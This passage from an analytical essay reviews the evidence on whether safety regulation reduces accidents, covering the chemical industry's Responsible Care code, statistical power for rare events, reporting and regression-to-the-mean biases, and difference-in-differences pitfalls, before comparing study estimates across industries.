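Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. Selection could easily explain this difference. King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions for their size and industry were more likely to join, and the same may be true of firms with more dangerous plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran controlled for plant size, unions, pollution, past OSHA inspections and fines, and the surrounding neighbourhood. These controls would still miss differences such as worn-out equipment, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable.

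Their instrument is the proportion of "hazardous air pollutants" in the toxic releases that a firm reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Federal law requires plants to control hazardous air pollutants with strict technology, so a firm that releases a high proportion of them has to cut pollution anyway.
2. Responsible Care also asks members to cut pollution. Joining therefore costs such a firm little extra, and it gains good publicity.
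3. If the proportion has no other connection with accidents, any difference in accidents between otherwise similar firms with high and low proportions comes from the difference in membership.

The data support the second step, since firms with a higher proportion were significantly more likely to join. The researchers then estimated two equations together, in a model called a bivariate probit:

firm joins if a₁·(proportion of hazardous pollutants) + a₂·X > e

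plant has an accident if b₁·(member) + b₂·X > v

X stands for the controls, and e and v for everything the data leave out. The model allows e and v to be correlated, and the estimated correlation was positive, so firms that joined for unrecorded reasons also tended to be more accident-prone. Once the model allows for this, membership appears to reduce accidents. The table gives the predicted rates for members' plants.

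| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without the code | With the code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Accidents related to process safety or the code | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

The first two results are significant only at the 10% level. For the average plant in the whole sample, the effect on all accidents was a fall of 1.8 per 100 plants. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a fall of about 4.0 to a rise of 0.4.

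The column of predictions for members' plants without the code is hard to believe. It implies that these plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. It also puts accidents related to process safety or the code at 6.70, above the 4.31 for all accidents, which include them. The researchers estimated each row separately, so the predictions could be inconsistent, but the contradiction shows how uncertain they are.

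Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, without using the instrument. This reduced the estimated fall to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a fall of roughly 30%, from 2.25 without the code to the actual rate of 1.59. This estimate is more believable, but it depends on the records capturing every important difference between the two groups.

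They value the avoided accidents at $180 million to $800 million a year, depending on which of the two estimates is used. They calculate both figures for 1,037 plants, the total that ever belonged to a member, but the number of yearly records suggests that only around 600 belonged to members at any one time. They also assume property damage of $26 million per accident, which seems high for a count that includes falls and other routine accidents.

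### Whether pollution rules could affect accidents directly

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three reasons to think that the proportion of hazardous pollutants affects accidents only through membership. First, the equipment that removes hazardous pollutants burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, whereas preventing accidents involves measures such as machine guards and pressure controls. Second, the EPA regulates what leaves a plant and OSHA regulates what happens inside it, with little coordination between them. Third, even if the pollution rules reduced workers' exposure to toxic chemicals, illnesses such as cancer take years to appear and would not be counted as accidents.

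The third argument covers only slow poisoning, but the list of hazardous air pollutants also includes chlorine and phosgene, and a leak of either can kill within hours. A plant that switches to safer chemicals because of the pollution rules may have fewer such leaks whether or not it joins Responsible Care.

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, introduced in 1992, could also bias the estimate. It is a binding rule for plants that hold large quantities of especially dangerous chemicals. If firms with a high proportion of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to come under this rule, the estimated effect of the voluntary code would include accidents that the standard prevented. The controls for industry and year would remove only part of this bias.

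Later data also cast doubt on the link between the instrument and membership. Li and colleagues used the same proportion but predicted the opposite effect, reasoning that firms already paying for expensive controls would be less willing to take on a voluntary programme. In their 2017 appendix to *The effects of third party certification*, firms with a higher proportion were significantly less likely to be members. Both explanations are plausible, and the two samples cover different years, but an instrument is less convincing when researchers can explain its effect in either direction.

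Li and colleagues also ran a similar model on later years. The table below gives coefficients from the bivariate probit, not percentages, with intervals calculated from the standard errors. A negative coefficient means that membership goes with fewer accidents.

| Study and years | Effect of membership | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 1988–2001 | −0.54 | −1.10 to +0.02 |
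| Li and colleagues (2014 version), 1995–2010 | +0.12 | −0.34 to +0.58 |
| Li and colleagues (2017 appendix), 1995–2004 | +0.49 | −0.12 to +1.10 |
| Li and colleagues (2017 appendix), 2005–2010 | −0.88 | −1.89 to +0.12 |

In 2014 Li and colleagues suggested that the code had worked only in its early years, or that other firms had since caught up with members. The last two rows fit the first explanation poorly, because the apparent benefit comes after 2005. None of the intervals excludes zero, so the differences between periods may be mostly noise. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is too fragile to use as a measure of what a voluntary code can achieve.

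### Certification by outsiders

The association approved compulsory certification in 2002. From 2005, every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. Members could choose a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one that combined it with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. The 2018 article covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010. The estimated effect on accidents was not statistically significant, including in versions that tried to correct for self-selection.

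"Not significant" does not mean that certification had no effect. The 2014 version, which covers 1,460 plants, puts the effect at an extra 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.27. The 95% interval is

0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or from −0.44 to +0.62 accidents per 100 plants.

Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period. Relative to that rate, the interval for the effect of certification runs from a fall of 54% to a rise of 76%. Certification could therefore have prevented a third of accidents or made them somewhat more common, but the interval excludes a reduction of much more than half.

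The interval is wide because members' plants had only 55 accidents in 16 years. They averaged 3.2 accidents a year before 2005 and 3.8 afterwards, while the other plants averaged 5.9 and 6.0. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, certification would have had to prevent about 0.76 accidents per 100 plants, or more than nine-tenths of the members' total. An improvement of 3% to 10%, like that from an OSHA inspection, would have been too small for the study to detect.

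With so few accidents, a statistically significant estimate for a single year can mean little. In the 2014 version, certification appears to reduce accidents significantly in 2009, when members' plants happened to have none. They had also had none in 2004, before certification began. In 2010 they had five, and the estimate turned positive.

The 2017 appendix covers the number of people injured at the same plants as in the published article. The estimate is 4.1 fewer injuries per 100 plants a year after certification, with an interval from 11.5 fewer to 3.2 more. This suggests a benefit but is also compatible with no effect.

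The design could also miss some of the effect. Many members did not need a certificate until late 2007, so the "after" period includes plants that auditors had not yet certified. Other firms may have begun preparing for certification before 2005. The association refused to give the researchers its membership records, so they had to assume that firms that were members in both 2001 and 2005 stayed members in between. Members had already adopted the code, so the study measures only what certification added.

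Certificates for management systems are common well beyond the chemical industry. One such standard for workplace safety was OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. A certificate shows that a firm has procedures for finding hazards, training staff and correcting mistakes, but does not guarantee a low accident rate. Li and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), in which plants certified to ISO 14001 improved their environmental performance. These results are encouraging for certification in general, but the record of Responsible Care suggests that pollution is a poor guide to accidents. Studies of voluntary certificates also face a selection problem, because firms that choose certification may differ from those that don't. This is less of a problem for studies of Responsible Care, because the association imposed certification on all its members at once.

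### Why pollution did not improve

Members had also promised to pollute less. King and Lenox followed the toxic releases of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm with its own average, a method that estimates the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the code made things worse, but they found no sign that it helped.

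Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants, while pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year. Certification doesn't seem to have solved the problem. A 2013 draft had reported that members' emissions fell after certification became compulsory, but the later *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covering 821 plants, found no discernible effect on average.

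Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think accidents were different from pollution because preventing them saves firms money. A safer plant has lower insurance bills and less risk of being sued. Much of the improvement can come from closer attention by managers, and workers have an interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often means rebuilding part of the plant, and the firm may gain nothing from it if the law does not cover the chemical.

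Non-members also save money by avoiding accidents, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that senior managers often neglect safety even when it would save money. In their view, requiring chief executives to sign reports, face their peers and order safety audits corrects that neglect. Li and colleagues use the same self-interest to explain why certification had no measurable additional effect, since plants would follow sensible safety rules without an auditor.

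The contrast could also come from the data. Plants report their emissions every year, while most plants never had a reportable accident. The two studies by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used different instruments. King and Lenox add that members may report their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The code may also have led non-members to improve, for example through training that members offered to suppliers and customers. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. If the code contributed to this decline, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit for pollution, and perhaps for accidents.

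### When firms keep such promises

A voluntary code without penalties can fail because firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and because members may benefit from its reputation without following it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could therefore benefit from the code even if their own plants became no safer.

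King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which could pass its findings to a regulator that could shut down a reactor. An auditor who certifies a chemical company has no comparable power.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. Regular inspection therefore seems to support voluntary effort. The study concerns compliance with environmental law, so its findings may not fully apply to accidents.

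Responsible Care may have weakened regulatory oversight of its members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that member plants received fewer planned OSHA inspections than other chemical plants, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. If planned inspections prevent injuries at chemical plants as they do at other hazardous workplaces, having fewer of them would cancel part of any benefit from the code. Regulators might do better to inspect member plants as often as others, at least until there is firmer evidence that membership makes a plant safer.

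## Rare events, changing reports and the timing of laws

A study needs about 49 accidents in its comparison group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a rule that halves the accident rate. It needs about 1,690 to detect a fall of 9.4%, the estimated effect of an inspection in California. Studies of airlines, reactors and chemical plants usually have far fewer. Some other common problems would remain even with more data. A rule can change how many accidents people report, and governments tend to pass laws just after disasters, often applying them to everyone at once or alongside other reforms.

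### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose two groups of plants have equal exposure and only one is under a new rule. Let y₁ be the number of accidents in the comparison group, y₂ the number in the regulated group, and R the true accident rate under the rule divided by the true rate without it. The measured ratio y₂/y₁ is an estimate of R. If accidents happen independently of one another, the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂), according to *Comparisons of 2 Intensities λ2 vs. λ1* (2012), a set of biostatistics course notes. In the notes' example, people driving home from work after a 24-hour shift had 58 crashes in 54,121 commutes, and those who had worked shorter shifts had 73 in 180,289. The crash rate was 2.65 times as high after the long shifts, but even with 131 crashes the 95% interval runs from 1.87 to 3.74.

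The number of accidents a study needs follows in four steps:

1. The result is significant at the 5% level if the logarithm of the measured ratio is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. For an 80% chance of such a result (a statistical power of 80%), the true value, ln R, has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.
3. Squaring both sides gives (ln R)² = 7.84 × (1/y₁ + 1/y₂).
4. With equal exposure, y₂ is about R × y₁, so

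y₁ = 7.84 × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

Difference-in-differences needs more accidents because it uses four counts, each affected by chance. The figures in the last column below apply if the two groups start with the same accident rate and the "before" and "after" periods are equally long.

| True fall in the accident rate | Comparison-group accidents, one period | Comparison-group accidents after the rule, difference-in-differences |
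|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17,200 | 34,100 |
| 9.4% | 1,690 | 3,300 |
| 20% | 354 | 669 |
| 50% | 49 | 82 |
| 75% | 20 | 29 |

At 3 accidents per million departures, roughly the American airline rate in the early 1980s, a comparison group would need 16 million departures to produce 49 accidents and more than 560 million to produce 1,690. Road traffic is more dangerous, but studies of it still have to cover a lot of driving. Sparks, Horosko and Smith (2019), in *Safety Experience of Large Trucks An Analysis of Sample Size Requirements*, calculated that detecting a 10% to 20% difference in safety between types of truck takes 1 to 2 billion kilometres.

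*Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* (2012) found that full Bayesian models, though more elaborate, need about as many accidents as simple ones. A researcher can also use the formula in reverse, to find the smallest effect that the available data could reveal. For example, with 100 accidents in the comparison group and a single period, a rule would have to prevent about 36% of accidents for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation recommends this kind of calculation before a road safety study begins.

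These are minimum numbers, because real accident counts usually vary more than the formula assumes. Weather, police enforcement and clerks' coding habits all shift the counts from year to year. If their variance is twice what the formula assumes, a study needs twice as many accidents. In an example from the course notes, a researcher named Coren compared Canadian road accidents on the Mondays around the spring clock change in 1991 and 1992. He found 8.6% more accidents just after the change than a week before it, with an interval of 2.9% to 14.5%. When Vincent repeated the analysis with ten years of data, the effect disappeared. One of Coren's two "before" Mondays was Easter Monday, a holiday for many people.

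Small counts make rankings unstable too. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of research on airline accidents, ranks eight major American airlines by their passengers' risk of death in three overlapping decades. The airline that ranked first in any one decade was in the bottom half in the other two.

### When there have been no accidents

Some of those airlines had no passenger deaths in a decade, which does not mean their risk was zero. For nuclear reactors, if the true rate is r accidents per reactor-year, the chance of no accident in n reactor-years is e^(−rn). It drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. A thousand reactor-years without an accident are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. To show that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years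 without an accident. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when colleagues report no complications.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the accident rate, which can mislead anyone who treats it as an estimate. Suppose a new type of reactor has run for 100 reactor-years without an accident, and an older type has had one accident in 1,000 reactor-years. If an analyst compares the limit for the new type (3 per 100) with the estimate for the older one (1 per 1,000), the new type looks 30 times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this makes comparisons between interventions incoherent.

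It also warns that multiplying upper limits together makes the result too pessimistic. If two backup systems have each passed 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on each failure rate is 3 per 1,000. But if both rates were that high, the chance of no failures in either set of tests would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The product of the two limits is therefore much more cautious than a 95% limit should be.

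*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends combining the record with other evidence. If similar reactors have had one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, another 1,000 reactor-years without an accident lower the estimate to 1 in 6,000. This is more useful than an upper limit of 3 per 1,000 from the 1,000 years alone, provided that the other reactors really are similar, which is usually disputed for a new technology.

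### Whether minor failures predict catastrophes

The usual response to a shortage of accidents is to count precursor events, which are much more common. The reasoning rests on an identity:

rate of major accidents = rate of minor failures × chance that a minor failure becomes a major accident

If a reform halves the number of minor failures, and the chance that each one becomes a major accident stays the same, major accidents halve too. But a plant that prevents small faults while neglecting its emergency equipment could have half as many minor failures, each twice as likely to become a major accident, and so have as many major accidents as before. Some common measures of safety count events that don't lead to major accidents, such as workers' falls and cuts. These measures are informative about major accidents only if the same careful management prevents both.

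Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, tested that idea at 1,086 American plants that stored dangerous chemicals. They matched each plant's injury and illness rate from 1996 to 2000 with its record of chemical accidents. Plants that had an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage had injury rates 24% lower than the others. The type of plant explains much of this difference, because poultry processors have high injury rates but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have low injury rates and hold many.

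Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant association between plants' injury rates and their chemical accidents after adjusting for the amount and danger of the chemicals on site. The data weakly suggested that plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year had more chemical accidents that hurt people (p = 0.14). Only 95 plants had an accident of that kind, and 53 had one of the more serious kinds, so the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

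The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows the danger of relying on the wrong precursor. The official panel on BP's refineries concluded that the company had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that its control of chemical hazards was acceptable.

The evidence from aviation is no more encouraging. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* describes a 1988 study that found no relation between airlines' incident rates and accident rates, and a 1990 FAA analysis that found no significant relation between near-collisions and collisions in the air. Barnett, a professor at MIT, compared major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Passengers' risk of death had a correlation of −0.10 with the rate of incidents and −0.34 with the rate of serious nonfatal accidents, so airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. The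 review advises against taking this literally. With about eight airlines, a correlation would have to exceed 0.7 in size to be statistically significant, and a single crash can change an airline's risk of death for the whole period.

Some evidence supports the use of precursors. The 1988 study found that smaller airlines with more FAA enforcement actions also had more accidents, though the accidents may have prompted the enforcement. Supervisors' ratings also predict bank failures, but this evidence has a similar weakness. Neither example shows that reducing the precursor reduces major accidents. The case for precursors is strongest where engineers can trace how they lead to accidents, as with emergency shutdowns, which require a reactor's safety systems to work. Even then, a low shutdown rate does not guarantee safety, as the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island illustrates.

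### Recorded accidents and real ones

Minor failures are also easier to leave out of the records than major accidents. The arithmetic is the same as for the violations that nuclear inspectors miss:

recorded accidents = true accidents × share reported

Suppose a plant has 100 accidents a year and reports half of them. A new law prevents 20 accidents a year and also requires better records, so the share reported rises to 75%. Recorded accidents go from 50 to 80 × 0.75 = 60, an increase of 20%, although actual accidents have fallen by 20%. If the share had risen only to 62.5%, recorded accidents would not have changed. Changes in reporting can also make a law look more effective than it is. A law that fines firms for each accident might reduce the share reported from 50% to 40%, and recorded accidents would then fall by 20% even if the work was as dangerous as before.

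A comparison group removes the error from a change in reporting only if its own reporting changes by the same proportion, which is unlikely when the law caused the change. A larger sample reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

Researchers can address this problem by counting outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths, or that someone other than the regulated firm records, such as the insurance claims used in the California study of inspections. This often leaves them with fewer events to study. They can also compare serious and minor accidents. If recorded minor injuries rise by 30% after a law while deaths stay level, fuller reporting is a more likely explanation than more dangerous work.

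A model of detection estimates the share of accidents that the records miss. A simple version needs only two independent lists. Suppose a regulator has records of 50 accidents, an insurer has records of 60, and 30 appear on both lists. The regulator has found half of the insurer's accidents, so it has probably found half of all accidents, and the true total is about 100. If serious accidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. Feinstein modeled nuclear inspections that miss some violations, and studied how the missed violations related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. Correcting for missed events is not enough when the regulator creates the event itself, as bank supervisors do when they close a bank.

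### Laws that follow disasters

Regression to the mean can make a useless law look effective. If an industry's true accident rate stays at 10 a year, about one year in twelve will have 15 or more accidents by chance. Suppose the legislature passes a safety law after each of these bad years. The bad years average 16.2 accidents and the years that follow average 10, a fall of 38% even though the laws do nothing. A longer baseline reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the researcher averages the bad year with four years of 10 accidents each, the apparent fall is still 11%.

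When a law is meant to prevent disasters, leaving out the bad year before it biases a study against the law if the study still counts any disaster afterwards. It is better to make the comparison with places that had an equally bad year but passed no law. A law that responds to a disaster in another country is also easier to evaluate, because the domestic accident record before the law need not have been unusually bad.

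The same thing happens at single plants when inspectors go where accidents have been frequent. If plants' yearly counts have a mean of μ, and σ² is the variance of their true rates, the count to expect next year at a plant that had y accidents this year is

μ + [σ² / (σ² + μ)] × (y − μ)

Suppose the counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8. Luck accounts for 4 of the 8, so σ² is 4 and the fraction in brackets is one half. We should expect a plant with 12 accidents this year to have 8 next year. Accidents will probably fall by about a third even if an inspector visits in between and achieves nothing. Road engineers have the same difficulty when they rebuild a junction after a run of crashes. SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, traces its research on these methods to a 1951 paper in the journal Biometrics.

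### Laws without a clean comparison

When a law covers every firm at once, researchers can sometimes compare firms that had to change a lot with firms that already met most of the requirements. This measures only the difference between the law's effects on the two groups. If the law reduces accidents by 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, the comparison shows a fall of only about 11% (1 − 0.8/0.9).

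It is also hard to separate the effects of measures introduced at the same time. Suppose every plant gets a new regulator and a new training programme in the same year, and accidents then fall by 30%. The data fit equally well if the regulator caused the whole fall, if the training did, or if each works only with the other. To separate the effects, a researcher needs some plants with each measure alone, some with both and some with neither. American nuclear power did not have this mix of plants after Three Mile Island.

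If firms respond to a rule before it starts, part of its effect falls in the "before" period. Suppose a government announces a rule a year before it starts. Accidents fall from 10 to 9 per 100 plants after the announcement and to 7 after the start, when they would otherwise have stayed at 10. A study that uses the year just before the start as its baseline finds a fall of 2 per 100 plants, although the rule caused a fall of 3. Firms may instead hurry to finish dangerous work before the rule starts, which raises the baseline and exaggerates the benefit. Researchers can avoid both errors by using the period before the announcement as the baseline, if the announcement date is clear and nobody expected the rule long before then.

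A rule's effects on the comparison group can bias a study in either direction. If a rule only moves dangerous work to unregulated plants nearby, the regulated plants might have 2 fewer accidents and their neighbours 2 more. Difference-in-differences would then show a benefit of 4, although the total has not changed. If the neighbours instead copy the safer methods, the estimate is too small. Researchers can treat nearby firms as a second affected group and use more distant ones for comparison. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of the first arrival of industries in parts of Puerto Rico, separates direct effects from spillovers, though it is about economic development rather than safety.

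### Laws that start at different dates

Baker and colleagues warned that two-way fixed effects, the usual regression for laws that start at different dates, can give an estimate with the wrong sign. In an invented example of how this error arises, each state would have 10 accidents every year without the law. The law prevents 1 accident in its first year and 4 in its second, perhaps because firms need time to replace their machines.

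| Accidents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these data, the regression averages two comparisons:

- State A adopts while B has no law: (9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1
- State B adopts while A already has the law: (9 − 10) − (6 − 9) = +2

The average is +0.5, so the law appears to cause accidents, although it prevented an average of 2 a year in the three state-years it covered. The error comes from the second comparison, which uses the growing benefit in State A as the trend that B would have followed without the law. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which illustrates the problem with overdose deaths, calls this a "forbidden comparison" and notes that the estimate can be positive even when every true effect is negative. A benefit that fades causes the opposite error. If the law prevented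 4 accidents in its first year and 1 in its second, the regression would give −5.5, compared with a true average of −3.

The benefits of safety laws plausibly grow over time, so older studies may understate them. Early adopters may also respond differently from late ones, for instance because the states with the worst records legislate first. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) identifies such differences as the condition under which the old and corrected methods give different results. The usual check on earlier trends is also affected, because *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* points out that differing effects can by themselves make a trend appear before the law in the older regressions.

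The corrected methods compare places with the law only to places without it. Rogers used one of these methods, the stacked version, to study medical devices. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of electricity demand from AI, explains that the stacked version gives each adoption date its own comparison group of places not yet affected.

In the example, this leaves only the first comparison, which correctly gives −1. But the researcher can't estimate the larger benefit in the law's second year, because by then every state has the law. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) describes this as a general limit of the corrected methods. It matters most for laws that eventually reach every state, because legislatures often want to know their long-term effects.

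The corrected estimates are also less precise, according to *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025). The paper proposes testing whether effects differ between early and late adopters, so that researchers can keep the simpler regression if the effects are the same. But with a few dozen accidents, such a test would probably miss even large differences.

The flaw may be less damaging in practice than the example suggests. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (2026), a large meta-analysis, compared conventional estimates with corrected ones and found that the negative weights behind these reversals are fairly infrequent and usually small. Using the old regression therefore doesn't by itself make an old study of a safety law wrong. If the study covered few accidents, chance may well have distorted its result more than the regression did.

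## What the cases show when set side by side

No single number describes how much safety regulation reduces accidents. The closest thing to a reliable average comes from two American lotteries that selected hazardous workplaces for inspection. Their results suggest that an inspection cuts injuries by 3% to 10%. Studies of airlines, reactors, banks and drugs measure other outcomes, mostly with weaker designs. There seem to be no estimates for half of the combinations of industry and intervention in the grid below.

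### The main estimates

The last column of the table grades each study's design, not the size of the effect. "Strong" means the study used a lottery. "Moderate" means it used a natural experiment or instrument that stands up to reasonable checks, and "weak" means it used one with a serious unanswered doubt. "Association" means it used none of these.

| Study | Industry and intervention | Design | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Causal claim |
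|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Workplaces: random inspection, California | Lottery, matched controls | Injury claims | −9.4% (−16% to −2%) | Strong |
| Johnson and colleagues | Workplaces: random inspection, federal | Lottery | Serious injuries | −9% over five years; −3% in the planned analysis (−6% to +0.2%) | Strong |
| Lewis-Beck and Alford | Coal mines: 1969 law | Interrupted time series | Death rate | Significant fall | Association |
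| Rose | Airlines: end of fare control | Break in trend | Accidents per departure | No significant change | Association |
| Funari | Airlines: FAA fines | Panel of airlines | Accidents and incidents per quarter (average 0.35) | +0.04 (−0.04 to +0.12) | Association |
| David and colleagues | Nuclear: reforms after Three Mile Island | Before and after | Risk of unplanned shutdown | −49% (−54% to −44%) | Association |
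| Benson | Nuclear: longer licence review | Regression across reactors | Event reports | Elasticity −0.41 (−0.62 to −0.20) | Association |
| *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* | Nuclear: compulsory risk assessment | Each reactor against its own past | Safety-related disruptions | −8% to −27% (range of estimates) | Weak |
| Hausman; Lei and Tsai | Nuclear: sale of reactors | Difference-in-differences | Initiating events | A fall; much smaller on reanalysis | Weak |
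| Kandrac and Schlusche | Thrifts: loss of supervisors | Difference-in-differences | Risky property, share of assets | +3.3 to +5.0 points (range of estimates) | Moderate |
| Correia and colleagues | Banks: strict examiners in 2008 | Instrumental variable | Chance of failure | +3.2 points (+1.9 to +4.5) | Moderate |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Drugs: approval just before a deadline | Adjusted comparison | Odds of a black-box warning | 3.3 times (1.2 to 8.7) | Association |
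| Rogers | Medical devices: move from Class II to Class I | Stacked difference-in-differences | Serious adverse events | Significant fall | Moderate |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Chemicals: voluntary code | Instrumental variable | Accidents per 100 plants | −1.8 (−4.0 to +0.4) | Weak |
| Li and colleagues | Chemicals: outside certification | Difference-in-differences | Accidents per 100 plants | +0.09 (−0.44 to +0.62) | Moderate |

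The interval for the planned federal analysis follows from its p-value of 0.07.

Some of the largest effects come from the weakest study designs. A study with no comparison group found that the risk of a reactor shutdown halved, while studies of inspections assigned by lottery found much smaller effects. These results don't show that inspections are less effective for their size than the nuclear reforms were, because one visit is a far smaller intervention than a decade of new rules, training and retrofits.

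### Where estimates are missing

In the grid, inspection and supervision count as enforcement of binding rules. The label "causal estimate" applies only where a study with a moderate or strong design measured accidents or failures. "None found" means no estimate turned up, though one may exist.

| | Binding rule or its enforcement | New agency | Non-binding standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Association only | None found | None found |
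| Nuclear power | Association only | None found | Association only |
| Finance | Causal estimate | None found | Association only |
| Pharmaceuticals | Association only | None found | None found |

The only causal estimate is that strict bank supervision during a crisis led to more failures. It does not measure the effect of the rules themselves. The evidence on medical devices alone would count as a second causal estimate, but the evidence on drugs is weaker.

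The column for new agencies is empty because the FAA, the NRC and the FDA each took charge of an entire national industry at once, leaving no comparison group. Abolishing the thrifts' supervisor after 2008 did leave one, but researchers have not used it to study failures.

The gap in aviation is surprising, given how many rules there are. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,578 federal transport regulations, 3,297 of them from the FAA. The researchers wanted to compare the cost of the rules with the deaths the rules prevented, but wrote that they had "no way of estimating" the number prevented, so they divided the cost by the deaths that still occurred.

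### Why the estimates cannot be averaged

The same odds ratio implies a larger proportional increase when the starting rate is lower. If 5% of drugs would otherwise get a black-box warning, multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises the share to 15%, about three times as many. If 40% would otherwise get one, the same odds ratio raises the share to 69%, less than twice as many.

An elasticity can be converted into a percentage effect only if we know how much the intervention changed. Benson's elasticity of −0.41 means that a licence review that takes 10% longer is associated with 4% fewer event reports, and one that takes twice as long is associated with 25% fewer.

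Even two effects stated as percentages may not be comparable. Halving unplanned shutdowns does not necessarily halve meltdowns, and a bank failure may be a sign that the supervisor is doing its job. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 points, or 94% of the average chance. Averaging that 94% increase with the 9.4% fall in Californian injuries would give the meaningless result that oversight increases accidents by 42%.

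Pooling the studies in the usual way would make things worse, because it weights each study by its precision, which reflects chance but not bias. The before-and-after study of reactor shutdowns has no comparison group, yet it would get nearly two-thirds as much weight as the Californian lottery study.

### Reviews of workplace enforcement

Pooling estimates makes more sense within one field than across fields. Several reviews have tried it for workplace enforcement, and they conclude that inspections probably prevent some injuries but differ on how many.

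The largest estimated reduction in injury risk, 25%, comes from Schubert and colleagues, who averaged the results of 12 studies. These include studies of safety reviews of American truck companies, coal mine inspections in the 1970s and visits to Swedish workplaces in 1985, along with both American lotteries. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, is 99%, so the average describes hardly any of the 12 well. The ten older studies give a 28% lower risk, and the two newer ones give an 11% lower risk (interval 4% to 17%).

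In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of all kinds of workplace safety measures and separated the results by study design. In controlled studies without randomisation, enforcement lowered the odds of injury by 5% over one to three years. The only study they accepted as a straightforward randomised trial, by Hogg-Johnson and others in Ontario, found a fall of 1%, with an interval from roughly a 10% fall to a 10% rise. That range is compatible with the results of either American lottery, but not with a 25% reduction. For follow-ups beyond three years, the review reports a 23% reduction in its text but 4% in its summary table, so its long-term figure is best ignored.

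*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) found that inspections had inconsistent effects in the short term. Where injuries fell, the decrease was about 10%, and one study with a longer follow-up found a 23% decrease. The reviewers rated all of this evidence as low or very low quality. Workers in the reviewed studies doubted that inspections did much, partly because an employer can fix a violation just long enough to mislead the inspector.

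I put more weight on the lotteries than on any of the pooled figures. The reviews add some evidence that the American results hold beyond the places studied, but most of the studies they cover are American too.

### One more measure and the whole regime

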